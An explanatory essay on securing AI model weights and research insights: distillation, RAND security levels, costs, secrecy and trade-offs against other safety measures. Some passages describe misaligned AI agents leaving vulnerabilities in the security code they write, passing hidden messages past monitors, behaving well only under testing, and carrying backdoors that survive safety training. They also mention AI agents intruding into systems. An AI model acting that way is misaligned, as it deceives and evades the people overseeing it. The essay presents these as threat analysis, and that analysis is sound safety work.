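Developers can make distillation slower and more expensive. The agencies advise them to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for groups of accounts that behave alike. They also recommend giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. The Next Web objects that an innocent customer under suspicion would have no way to find out that their answers were worse. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the US government's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories, and two months later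 he published *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. A developer that sells a model's best outputs to millions of people probably can't stop a determined competitor from collecting a good sample of them.

### Can a developer keep its methods secret?

Algorithmic insights are harder to guard than weights because they are scattered among files and people, and a thief needs only one copy. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, these insights include methods used before and during pre-training (such as a new network architecture), methods used in post-training, and ways to get faster or better answers from a finished model.

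A rival that steals the best of these methods early can make up for a shortage of chips. Between 2012 and 2023, as methods improved, the computing needed to bring a language model to a fixed level of performance fell by half about every eight months. At that rate, a result that takes 80,000 chips today would take 10,000 in two years.

DeepSeek is the usual example. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading US models on several benchmarks, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit this at least partly to better algorithms, while the US agencies stress distillation. Neither would have required another developer's weights. The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading. DeepSeek itself said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending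 on hardware at well over $500 million.

The RAND team identified 44 attack vectors for insights, in nine categories, compared with 38 for weights. Who can use them matters more than the number. For weights, RAND's experts had given amateurs the lowest score on every human-intelligence method. For insights, they rated human intelligence and other non-cyber threats as highly feasible for every grade of attacker, including amateurs. An employee may unintentionally reveal a new training method at a conference, and a limit on outgoing data can't prevent that.

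These ratings are the informed opinions of 20 experts whom RAND consulted around a workshop in May 2025, and they are more than a year old. But the workshop participants' main example is hard to dispute. The attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is simple enough that someone could have revealed it in an overheard phone call.

RAND matches five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) to its five grades of attacker. ISL1 and ISL2 consist largely of ordinary good practice, including giving people only the information they need. ISL3 adds formal classification of secrets, programmes against insider threats, separated networks and checks on suppliers. ISL4 and ISL5 may require isolated, shielded buildings, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. At every level, a developer also has to protect the weights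 of the relevant models, partly because the weights can reveal some of the methods used to make the models.

The main principle behind the upper levels is compartmentalisation, which means dividing a secret so that few people know all of it. It suits research poorly, because many engineers have to understand a training method to use it. Keeping some insights secret may also achieve little. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before it answers, competitors can see that the idea works and try to reproduce it. RAND advises companies to consider how long an insight will stay valuable before someone else discovers it, but takes no position on which insights they should keep secret.

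Stolen insights and stolen weights are useful to different thieves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, is a method that trains models on people's judgements of their answers. A rival that learned of it before its inventors published it could have improved every language model it trained afterwards, but a terrorist group without a large cluster of chips could have done little with it except sell it.

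### What are a few months worth?

Delay is most useful when somebody has work to do in the meantime. Suppose a new model can find flaws in widely used software, and its developer lets software companies use it before anyone else. If they fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, 41% are left after four months and 21% after seven. An attacker who has to wait for an open-weight model finds far fewer targets than one who stole the weights on the first day. (The rates are invented, but the pattern holds for any steady repair effort.)

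A four-month delay would help much less against a new pathogen, since vaccines and protective equipment take longer. The delay achieves little if the developer tells nobody what its model can do, because defenders then start work only when attackers do. A lead might also let a developer slow down at a dangerous point.

The sceptic's argument also assumes that someone will publish a comparable model. That has been a good assumption so far, but open-weight developers may stop publishing when their models become dangerous enough, or governments may stop them. The companies behind the July letter are campaigning against premature restrictions of this kind. If a dangerous ability never appears in an open-weight model, stealing a closed model could give that ability to people who would otherwise not have it for years.

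The sceptic's argument is weaker for models that developers keep for themselves, such as the research model that attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, and published estimates of the lag cover only released models. A rival could still reach the same abilities through its own research or leaked insights, but that takes time, whereas theft could end the developer's lead at once. The thief could also train its own models on the stolen model's answers, and the developer couldn't stop this by closing accounts or degrading the answers.

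The answer also depends on who the likely thief is. Last year's open-weight model may be good enough for a gang that wants to write convincing scam emails, and guarding the newest model does little to stop it. A group that wants help with a weapon needs the first available model that is good enough, so the date of an open-weight release matters more to it than a quiet theft by a foreign state, unless that state publishes or shares the model. A state that competes at the frontier has chips, engineers and its own laboratories, and can use every route. An article in Just Security argues that extracted abilities could reach China's military and intelligence services, which would be a concern even if no terrorist got them.

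The sceptic is therefore right about a released model whose dangerous abilities will soon appear in an open-weight one, especially if nobody uses the time before then to prepare. The case for strong weight security is much stronger for an unreleased model that is well ahead of the public ones, or for a model whose safeguards block abilities that no published model has. But a developer that fears a rival state must also protect its insights, because a competitor with those insights and enough chips could build the next model and take the lead without stealing the weights.

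## What does strong security cost, and what harm could it do?

Few employees need to read the weights, so a company can restrict access to them without changing most people's work much. Protecting insights is more intrusive because researchers use and discuss them all day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the third level of insight security to restrict staff noticeably. The fourth and fifth levels would require a company to work in a fundamentally different way.

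### How does security slow research?

*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a forum post by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a personal view of how strong security would be likely to delay researchers. They would have to wait for approval to run some experiments or use certain tools, and wait again if a false alarm locked their workspace. Their company might not let them export large results, in case the data revealed too much about the weights. They would also have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and would see fewer results from other teams.

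Waiting for approval slows short experiments the most. If an experiment takes a day and approval takes another, a researcher who needs each result before planning the next experiment gets through half as many. The same wait adds only 7% to a two-week training run. The Apollo researcher thinks safety research may suffer more than work on new abilities, because much of it involves trying things on the most capable model and seeing how it responds. That seems plausible, though people can often do something else while they wait.

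At the fourth level of insight security, staff need approval to publish and must report certain relationships. They must also take holidays, partly so that irregularities come to light while they are away. The fifth level adds on-site living quarters and bars anyone from working in more than one of the most secret compartments, although AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas.

The fourth level also bans AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. The company could run its own assistant inside the isolated network, but the Apollo researcher expects strict limits on using the newest models this way until someone has shown they are trustworthy. These restrictions will hold the company back more as the models get better at research.

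Some precautions could make security worse. A company that distrusts outside software can write its own, but new internal tools have far fewer users than popular public ones, so their flaws are more likely to go unnoticed.

All of this is informed opinion, and none of these works measures how much security slows research. The experts that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that the strictest measures are costly but necessary against the strongest attackers. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets are worth the disruption.

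### What would it cost in money and time?

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo of RAND, gives the largest published figure. It proposes that the US government build highly secure data centres and run them in partnership with companies. The table lists his estimate alongside some published timetables.

| Goal | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | About one year, with private money | Gekker and colleagues |
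| SL4 | Two to three years, with private money | Gekker and colleagues |
| SL5 | At least five years, with help from national security agencies | Gekker and colleagues |
| The option of SL5 | Ready by 2028 or 2029, then six months to switch | Thiergart and colleagues |
| Full-scale SL5 data centres | Tens of billions of dollars | Nevo |

Nevo's figure is for entire data centres, which would be expensive even with ordinary security, so it doesn't isolate the cost of the extra protection. Estimates of the extra staff needed are harder to find. The SL5 draft requires people to work in pairs in the most sensitive areas, which means paying two people for some jobs that one could do.

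The timetables for SL5 are hard to reconcile unless much of the preparation has already begun. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, by default, developers would probably automate AI research before anyone reached SL5.

### Can a careful developer be too careful?

A developer that loses its lead because security slows its research may be no better off than one that loses it through theft. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, takes this objection seriously in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He wrote the post in early 2025, when he thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. He argues that a company couldn't accept a security measure that slowed it by "say, 50%", or that annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a rival. He thinks most single measures would slow a company far less, but he warns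 that some traditional ones could destroy the advantage they are meant to protect. For example, American AI companies depend on many foreign researchers, who would have to leave if everyone needed a US security clearance.

A simple case with invented numbers shows when the objection holds. Suppose a careful developer is six months ahead of a less careful rival. Over the next year, it has a 40% chance of losing its weights to that rival, which would eliminate the lead. Strict security lowers the chance to 10% but slows the developer's research, while the rival does not slow down.

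| Choice | Lead after a year without theft | Average lead, allowing for theft |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security | 6 months | 3.6 months |
| Strict security, 5% slower | 5.4 months | 4.9 months |
| Strict security, 10% slower | 4.8 months | 4.3 months |
| Strict security, 25% slower | 3 months | 2.7 months |
| Strict security, 50% slower | None | None |

Strict security pays off here if it slows research by less than about 17%. In general, the largest slowdown worth accepting is

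(*L* ÷ *T*) × (*p* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*),

where *L* is the lead, *T* is the length of the period, *p* is the chance of theft with ordinary security and *q* is the chance with strict security.

The acceptable slowdown depends heavily on the chance of theft with and without strict security. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay that calls for much stronger security, warns that a rival could match trillions of dollars of work by stealing one file. Someone who shares that fear and puts the chance of theft at 95% could accept a slowdown of up to 47%. But if strict security only lowers the chance from 40% to 35%, the developer could accept a slowdown of at most 4%.

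That second case could arise if partial security achieves little. According to *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, a post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, companies need SL5 to get most of the benefits of security. The Apollo researcher disagrees, because lower levels still reduce the number of groups that can steal a model. A state that steals one will probably try to keep it from terrorists too. The table can't settle this disagreement because it covers only the lead over one rival, not what a criminal or terrorist might do with the weights.

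The developer can also change its level of security during the year. A 25% slowdown delays progress by three months if it lasts all year, but only about three weeks if it lasts three months. Nevo therefore wants the government and companies to develop the tools now, which wouldn't slow AI research, and decide later when to use them.

Brundage thinks strong security is worth the trouble. He thinks developers should concentrate on protecting weights and accept that many of their methods will leak. He wants stealing a model to cost much more than training one. He also thinks companies and governments can make security cheaper by sharing what they learn.

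### Why do companies spend too little on security?

A company that pays for security gets only part of the benefit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and that a $200 million measure would lower the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The measure would save the company $100 million on average, so the company has no financial reason to pay for it. But the measure would save the company and everyone else a total of $1 billion on average, five times its cost.

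Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that puts a backdoor in a company's model for use in wartime. The backdoor doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to spend heavily to prevent it. Brundage adds that the public may never learn of a breach, in which case the company's reputation doesn't suffer either.

Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that adopts strong security on its own may fall behind rivals that don't. Requiring strong security of every company could help. In the earlier example, if both developers slowed down by 25%, the careful one would keep its lead of six months of full-speed work. With the lower risk of theft, its average lead would be 5.4 months instead of 2.7.

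However, a national rule doesn't slow foreign competitors, so the original table still applies when the rival is in another country. A burdensome mandate could then reduce the lead it was supposed to protect. This is a good reason to mandate less burdensome measures first and keep the most disruptive ones for models that clearly need them.

Public funding makes most sense for things that many developers can use. Brundage prioritizes confidential computing and well-documented, openly available software that lets employees use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. Gekker and colleagues also suggest tax incentives, government contracts that depend on verified security, and legal protection for companies that follow good practice. They warn that SL5 would need support for longer than most governments stay in office. Money alone can't make up for lost research time, so a company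 in a close race might refuse even a free security system that was slow to use.

### Does secrecy hide dangerous work?

A company could use security as an excuse to keep awkward facts from outsiders. It could refuse evaluators access to a dangerous model, veto publications that mention problems, and divide its staff so that few people understand the whole project. Staff who would want to object might then not know enough to realise that they should. The fourth level of insight security includes "canary traps", in which a company gives different people slightly different false information to find out who leaks it. These could expose whistleblowers as well as spies.

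This objection applies most strongly to protecting insights. Keeping weights secret doesn't require a company to hide test results, accidents or its plans for a model. The RAND report also includes whistleblower reporting and protection at its second security level, well before most of the severe restrictions. An employee should be able to report a danger to a regulator without giving away the weights or a training method.

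Outside evaluators can also do much of their work without a copy of the weights. They need to question the model at length and, for some tests, train it further or read its reasoning. A developer could let vetted evaluators do this on its own computers, with the same limits on outgoing data that apply to staff. For example, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could read agents' transcripts that the public couldn't see.

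Outside researchers' current access is often much worse. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), they often share a single connection to a model and quickly reach its usage limit, so they can't test it thoroughly before release. A developer could raise the limit without giving anyone the weights.

Auditors create some risk, since a spy could bribe one as well as an employee. But independent checks seem worth the risk of letting a few more vetted people work inside the secure network. It is harder to settle who decides what auditors may publish. OpenAI had the right to redact unpublished information from the investigators' report. If the developer always makes the final decision, it can hide embarrassing facts along with real secrets, so an independent body could review disputed redactions.

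### Who controls a model that nobody can steal?

Strong security could leave a very powerful technology with one company or government. If SL5 costs tens of billions of dollars and needs help from intelligence agencies, small developers can't achieve it alone. A government might then choose one company to work with and restrict the others. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post by an Apollo researcher, says the US government would probably have to do this, or start its own project, to stop very advanced AI from spreading. The post also advises companies to build secure systems early, since doing so could help persuade the government to choose them.

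People who fear that one company or government will have exclusive control of an AI model may see theft as a crude safeguard, because that control would not last long if others could copy the model.

Theft is a poor way to share power, though. The people most able to steal a well-guarded model work for powerful states, and they have no reason to give it to the public. If they lose control of it, a criminal group may get it next. A legislature or court could instead require a company to share the benefits of a model or give others access to it, and attach conditions that a thief would ignore.

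Security can also restrain the people in charge. If changes to a model need several approvals and leave a permanent record, an executive will find it harder to make the model secretly serve their own interests. This works only if the executive can't overrule the approvers or erase the record. Gekker and colleagues recommend independent audits of public-private partnerships, possibly through a joint board of government and industry, so that neither side dominates. Such a board might still not protect the public from government and industry, so it would need members who work for neither.

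Expensive security favours large organisations, although security alone doesn't determine who benefits from a model. Publishing secure software designs, as Brundage proposes, would help smaller developers protect their models. Shared secure data centres could also reduce large organisations' advantage if the government gave several companies access to them.

### Would rivals race harder if they couldn't see each other?

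Espionage sometimes reduces tension between governments. Suppose a government fears that a foreign rival will automate AI research within six months. It may tell its own developers to skip safety tests to keep up. If a spy then reports that the rival is three years away, the government can let its developers finish the tests. Espionage can also help governments check, imperfectly, whether others are keeping an agreement to slow down. Better security would remove some of this reassurance, and each side might assume that the other is close to automating AI research or is breaking the agreement.

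A spy could also report that the rival is only two months behind, which might make a government hurry more. Better information calms a race only if it shows that the rival is less of a threat than the government feared.

Weak security can also encourage racing, because a developer that expects its model to be stolen next month has little reason to use its lead for careful testing. Stealing the weights gives a rival the model itself, which is much more than information about the developer's progress.

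Governments can learn about each other's progress without anyone stealing weights. Developers could publish test results, and countries could let inspectors check how many chips a project uses or whether it has paused a training run. These arrangements would take trust and time to negotiate, and some countries would refuse. Until they exist, the loss of reassurance is a real drawback of protecting insights and research plans, but it is a much weaker reason to leave the weights exposed.

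### Which security projects do experts put first?

The broadest attempt to set priorities is the July 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues. Fourteen people at a workshop rated the importance of possible projects: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Seven others rated the effort each project would take. The researchers then counted existing work on each project and calculated

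cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ [average effort × (existing efforts + 1)].

The "+ 1" stands for the new project, which has to share the credit with whatever others are already doing.

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | Hub for security guides and tools |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming |
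| 3 | Rules for what AI agents may access | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for AI agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Study of how AI could attack its own host systems |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing information about threats and incidents |
| 7 | Methods for auditing companies and systems | Technical security standards |
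| 8 | Tamper-proof weight module | Study of how AI abilities could affect society |
| 9 | Mathematical proof that a system can't take certain actions | Standard vocabulary |
| 10 | Risk management for AI agents | Government background checks for sensitive staff |

The project ranked most important would use threats to deter theft rather than security measures to block it. For example, the US could promise sanctions against any country that steals model weights. Such a threat might discourage a state but would do little to stop an AI agent, or a thief who expects to go unnoticed.

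The hub came first for cost-effectiveness, with a score of 2.29, because it would be easy to set up, despite its low importance score. Auditing methods would come second with 1.74, but the researchers ranked them only by importance. Confidential computing scored only 0.02, though the experts agreed more about its importance than about that of any other project in the two lists. Its low score means one more project would add little for the effort, so it isn't a reason to abandon the existing work.

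The exact order of the projects isn't very reliable. The researchers converted the experts' ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a single 5 counts as much as ten 4s. If one of 14 experts changed a 4 to a 5, a project's average importance would rise by about 6.4 points. The first and fifth projects are only 5.9 points apart, so one changed rating could change which project ranks first.

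Three of the agenda's authors, Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments. Lahav and Omer Nevo co-founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop, and the projects with the second- and third-highest cost-effectiveness scores could increase demand for its services. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring AI agents and could also benefit from several of the agenda's recommendations.

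The authors disclose all this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias in the method and the recommendations. The workshop participants, not the authors, rated the projects' importance. But the authors found many of the participants through professional networks, so those participants may share some of the authors' assumptions. The experts disagreed more than average about the importance of auditing and red-teaming.

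## How does security compare with other safety measures?

Gekker and colleagues compared security projects only with one another, but developers and governments also have to decide how to divide spending between security and other ways of making AI safer. The main alternatives are alignment training, use safeguards, capability evaluations (tests of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon), controls on who can get and run advanced chips, agreements to slow development, and society's defences, such as vaccines and well-maintained software.

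The table rates how far each measure could reduce five threats if it worked as intended. "Much" means the measure could prevent most of the threat by itself. "Some" means it deals with part of the threat or limits the damage, and "little" means it makes hardly any difference. The ratings are rough judgements, and a reasonable person could move several by one step.

| Measure | Theft | Tampering | Harmful use by customers | Misaligned action | Misuse by the developer |
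|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | Much | Some | Little | Some | Little |
| Alignment training | Little | Little | Some | Much | Little |
| Use safeguards | Little | Little | Much | Some | Little |
| Capability evaluations | Some | Some | Some | Some | Little |
| Chip controls | Some | Little | Little | Some | Some |
| Agreements to slow development | Little | Little | Some | Some | Some |
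| Society's own defences | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |

### What can each measure do about each threat?

Of these measures, only security can prevent most theft. Alignment training and use safeguards do little against a thief, who can remove them from the stolen copy. Evaluations help a developer decide which models to guard most heavily. Chip controls don't stop anyone from copying a model, but they limit how many copies a thief can run, which matters more to a state that wants millions of answers than to a group with a few dangerous questions. An agreement to slow development doesn't stop anyone from breaking into a developer's servers. Society's defences can't prevent theft, but they can limit the harm that follows. For example, Bengio and colleagues mention systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA and flag dangerous sequences. These work whether or not the buyer used a stolen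 model.

Security stops intruders from tampering with the weights or the training code, but it does not stop strangers from planting bad text on public websites. Alignment training is a poor remedy for tampering, since standard safety training has failed to remove a backdoor in experiments. A use safeguard may block an answer about nerve agents but may miss a deliberate flaw in a computer program, because it looks much like an accidental one. Evaluations can reveal sabotage that makes a model less capable, though they will probably miss a behaviour that needs a rare trigger. Chip controls and slower development hardly affect tampering. Society can limit the damage by keeping offline backups and having people who can take over when an AI system fails.

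Security does little about the harm customers do with a model, because they already have permission to use it. Safeguards on use can do much more, but a patient customer can divide a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, someone who wants to steal a car asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch, and in another which wires should touch. A well-aligned model may refuse requests that nobody anticipated, but it can't refuse a plan when each conversation contains only part of it. Evaluations before release show which abilities need blocking. Chip controls do little because customers use the developer's chips. A slowdown delays customers' access to a dangerous ability, and society's defences reduce the harm that ability can do.

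Alignment training is the only measure that deals with the cause of misaligned action. Security can confine an agent and limit its access, which might have prevented the 2026 intrusions by AI agents, but it can't stop an agent from doing harm with access it legitimately has. An agent that writes a company's software, for instance, could put a flaw in it without breaking any access rule. A filter that stops customers from using a model to hack may also stop some hacking that no customer requested. Evaluations indicate how much damage a misaligned model could do. Chip controls make it harder for an escaped model to find somewhere to run, and well-maintained software gives it fewer ways into other people's computers. A slowdown in AI development gives researchers time to improve alignment.

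Most of these measures are weakest against misuse by the developer, because the developer is in charge of them. It controls access to the weights, chooses the aims of alignment training and can switch its filters off. 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a career guide, warns that a secure and aligned AI system could still help whoever controls it to seize power. Evaluations may show the public what a company has built, but they can't stop the company from using it. A government can limit a company's access to chips, and an agreement can require outsiders to monitor large training runs, but neither helps much if the government is misusing the model. Laws, courts and independent audits are the relevant social defences.

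No measure rates "much" against tampering or against misuse by the developer. These two threats therefore need several partial defences, however much a developer spends on preventing theft.

### Which measures rely on security?

A developer that finds its new model can help design a pathogen might keep the model for internal use, offer it only to vetted scientists, or add a filter that blocks questions about viruses. These restrictions apply only to the copy that the developer runs, so they would not constrain someone who stole the weights.

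A thief can train away a stolen model's alignment just as they can train away its refusals. Ladish pointed out in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that many alignment plans also depend on the people running the model being cautious. OpenAI planned at the time to use AI systems of roughly human ability to do alignment research. A thief under pressure might prefer to use the same systems for research that makes AI more capable.

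Ladish also expects thieves to be less cautious than developers, because cautious people are less likely to steal a model. This seems right for criminals but is less certain for states, since a government that runs a model it can't control puts itself at risk and may well know it.

Agreements to slow development rely on security because a country has little reason to hold back if its rival can steal the results of earlier work. A long pause makes this problem worse, because the risk of theft adds up over the years and nobody releases a newer model that would make the old one less valuable.

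Second, each side has to know that the other is keeping its word. 80,000 Hours argues that a treaty or negotiated pause would be very difficult if countries couldn't verify what others were building and running. It recommends work on chips that can prove their identity and location to a registry, and on packaging that reveals whether someone has opened or moved a chip. This equipment has to withstand a national government that wants to cheat.

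Chip controls rely on tools similar to those used in information security. They also depend on weight security, because a country that can't get enough chips to train a frontier model may still have enough to run a stolen one. Society's defences depend least on weight security, although they benefit from the delay it provides.

### What does security rely on?

Security also depends on other safety measures. Without evaluations, a developer has to guess which models justify the most expensive protection. If a model has no use safeguards, a criminal may not bother to steal its weights, because anyone with an ordinary account can get the same dangerous answers. The criminal would still have some reason to steal the weights, since the developer can close an account, but security would prevent much less harm.

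Security may also come to rely on alignment. Developers increasingly use AI agents to write code and to build the next generation of models. If these agents also write and check the software that protects the weights, a misaligned one could leave a vulnerability for itself or its successor to exploit. 80,000 Hours adds that AI systems can exchange messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, so monitoring designed for human staff might not detect them cooperating. A developer could keep people in charge of its most sensitive code, but it would lose some of the speed it wanted from the agents.

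### How would a developer compare security with safeguards?

The choice depends on the circumstances, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that without protection, customers would do 1 unit of harm with a model, and there is also a 20% chance that someone steals the weights and causes 5 units of harm. The risk of theft adds 1 unit on average, so the expected harm is 2 units.

Safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm customers cause leave 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 units of harm. Security that lowers the chance of theft to 5% leaves 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 units. A developer that can afford only one of them should choose safeguards. Using both leaves 0.35 units.

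The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Neither | Safeguards only | Security only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 2 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| A theft causes 10 units of harm | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| A theft causes 1 unit of harm | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| Safeguards prevent only half the harm by customers | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Security lowers the chance of theft only to 15% | 2 | 1.1 | 1.75 | 0.85 |
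| Safeguards make theft half as likely again | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.48 |

Security comes out ahead when

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *r* × *C*,

where *p* and *q* are the chances of theft without and with security, *H* is the harm from a theft, *r* is the share of customers' harm that safeguards prevent, and *C* is the harm customers would do without them. With the original numbers, security wins if a theft would cause more than 6 units of harm.

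The last row assumes, as Anthropic expects, that blocking other ways to access a model's abilities makes theft more attractive. In that row, safeguards raise the chance of theft from 20% to 30% without security, and from 5% to 7.5% with it. Safeguards are still worth having, but they now leave more harm unprevented than security does.

The example also shows that the order of spending matters. Once the developer has good safeguards, theft accounts for 1 of the remaining 1.1 units of harm. Adding security then removes about two thirds of the remaining harm, compared with 38% at the start. A company that has worked hard on refusals and filters may therefore gain more by spending its next dollar on security.

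Nobody knows the real numbers, and the chance of theft is especially uncertain. In his interview for Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo asked how many employees a company could trust with the model weights. If 50 people can read them and the company is 98% sure that each is trustworthy, the chance that at least one leaks them is about 64%. With five such people, it is about 10%. Nevo used the 98% figure as an illustration, to show that even highly trusted staff together pose a serious risk. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected states had already stolen model weights, but he offered no evidence of a particular theft.

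The example leaves out two threats from the first table, misaligned action and misuse by the developer. If they together added 2 units of harm, and neither measure affected them, the total would start at 4 and fall only to 2.35 with both measures in place. Someone who believes these threats are much larger than theft has good reason to rank security lower, even if it works perfectly.

### Which measures are easiest to understand and test?

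Ladish thinks security is more tractable than alignment, partly because people have long experience protecting secrets, and most of the methods thieves might use against an AI company have already worked elsewhere. But his own examples show that understanding a problem isn't enough to solve it. By his account, the US spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter, and China still stole many of the designs through the less secure companies among the many that worked on the project.

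Alignment researchers have trouble even defining success. Developers mostly train models to give answers that people rate highly, but people sometimes prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and the model praises the poem without mentioning the mistake. On other questions, such as euthanasia for a relative in a coma, people disagree about what a good answer is.

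Safeguards on use are easier to define, since developers can list what they want to block. But an explanation of the weaknesses in a country's defences against biological attack may help a health official or a terrorist, and the model can't always distinguish between them. Chip controls apply to physical objects, which inspectors can count. Society's defences may be the least understood measures, since Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well most of them work against AI risks.

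Safeguards have an even greater advantage in testing. Anyone can try to get past them, and the developer finds out within minutes whether an attempt worked. One public project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers can train models against attacks like these, but that doesn't rule out new ones.

Security is harder to test against the strongest attackers. A company can hire experts to attack its systems, but Ladish points out that state hackers are better than the best of those experts. States can also place a spy on the staff or threaten a supplier's employees, which hired testers can't do. Ladish concludes that developers need a government's help to find out whether they could stop an attack by a state.

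The absence of alarms isn't a reliable test of security either. In an attack that began in 2019, hackers whom investigators linked to Russian intelligence broke into SolarWinds, whose software manages other organisations' networks. They used its updates to install malware at more than 200 chosen targets. Nevo says they had about 14 months of undetected access, even though the victims included Microsoft and the security company FireEye. During that time, any of these organisations could have looked at its record and concluded that its defences worked.

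Locks, passwords and disk encryption work the same way whether or not an auditor is present, but an AI model may respond to being tested. This is a problem for alignment training and capability evaluations. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model could therefore behave well, or hide a dangerous ability, only while somebody is checking.

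### Which measures last, and which depend on the agent's design?

80,000 Hours says one drawback of a career in AI security is that the technology changes fast and the work won't always last. This applies more to some kinds of security than others. Software written for one generation of chips may be useless on the next, but vetting staff and centralising weights can protect several generations of models.

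Safeguards need more frequent repair because attackers keep finding new ways past them. Alignment methods can last for years, but developers have to apply them to each new model and recheck the result. A capability test loses much of its value once every leading model passes it. Chip controls need new thresholds as chips improve. Some social defences last longest. For example, a laboratory that screens DNA orders can keep doing so whichever model is leading, though it will need to add new sequences to its list.

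These differences are closely related to how much each measure depends on an AI agent's design. Alignment training depends on it heavily because it works by changing the model. Tools that try to read a model's internal computations also depend heavily on its design. Some researchers want to prove mathematically that a model can't do certain things, but their methods don't yet work on large models. Monitors that read a model's reasoning only work if the model writes it down.

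Guarding a weights file depends much less on the AI system's design than some other safety measures do, but security isn't the only measure with this advantage. A vaccine works whichever model helped design the pathogen, or if none did. Controls on chips and limits on large training runs work on any system that needs a lot of computing, although a new design that needed far less would weaken both. Independence from the system's design is therefore a good reason to include security among the safety measures, but not by itself a reason to put it first.

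### Who puts security first?

80,000 Hours gives AI security its "Recommended" rating and says it may be the best way for people well suited to it to make a difference. Its guide also claims that most of the worst outcomes from AI result from security failures. Its examples are a rogue state that steals weights, terrorists who get past a model's safeguards, an AI system that subverts its monitors, and a major power that trains a model in secret. The claim is plausible because the guide's definition of security also covers use safeguards, the control of misaligned systems, and treaty verification. But only the first example involves theft, so the claim gives less support for spending on protecting weights in particular.

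The rating is also career advice, so it takes into account how many qualified people are available. 80,000 Hours thinks that security experts are scarce in AI safety, which could be true even if security isn't the most important field.

Surveys of experts allow a more direct comparison. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society how strongly they agreed that leading developers should adopt each of 50 practices. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

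| Practice | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 1.88 |
| Safety restrictions on the model's use | 1.80 |
| Alignment techniques | 1.75 |
| Protection against espionage | 1.63 |
| Military-grade information security | 1.40 |
| Average of all 50 practices | 1.39 |

Security scored below the other measures here, but this is weak evidence that the experts thought it less important. They could agree strongly with every practice, and on average about 85% of them supported each one. Agreement that a company should do something also doesn't show how much the company should spend on it. The lower score for military-grade security may reflect doubts about the cost or about whether a company could achieve it.

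*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), part of a European policy debate, surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. They instead stressed scrutiny by outsiders, evaluation before harm occurs, and transparency. The panel included specialists in discrimination and democratic processes as well as weapons and critical infrastructure. An unfair hiring system does harm even if nobody steals it, so experts who worry about such harms have good reason to put openness ahead of secrecy.

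*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest explanation of why some experts rank security lower. In it, 53 specialists rated areas of technical research from a list of 105, scoring each from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability. Importance meant how far solving the area's main problems would reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). Tractability meant whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The researchers multiplied the two average scores to get a score for "promise".

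Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow came first, with 21.25 out of 25. Three kinds of evaluation and the monitoring of AI agents took the next four places. Security engineering scored poorly, although the experts considered it very important. They rated access control, supply chains, management of the keys to the weights, and confidential computing among eight areas that were highly important but not tractable with that much money and time. An area rated 5 for importance and 2.5 for tractability, for example, would score only 12.5.

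This can be consistent with Ladish's view that security is tractable, because he meant that the problem needs effort more than new science. He also guessed, without much confidence, that the highest level of security might take a third of an AI company's budget. At that price, $10 million would cover only a small part of a large developer's security costs.

The survey gives less support to his contrast between security and alignment. The other areas in the "important but not tractable" group concern a deep understanding of models, including how they reason and how to identify the knowledge they contain. By this measure, some of the basic research behind alignment and the engineering behind security both need more money and time.

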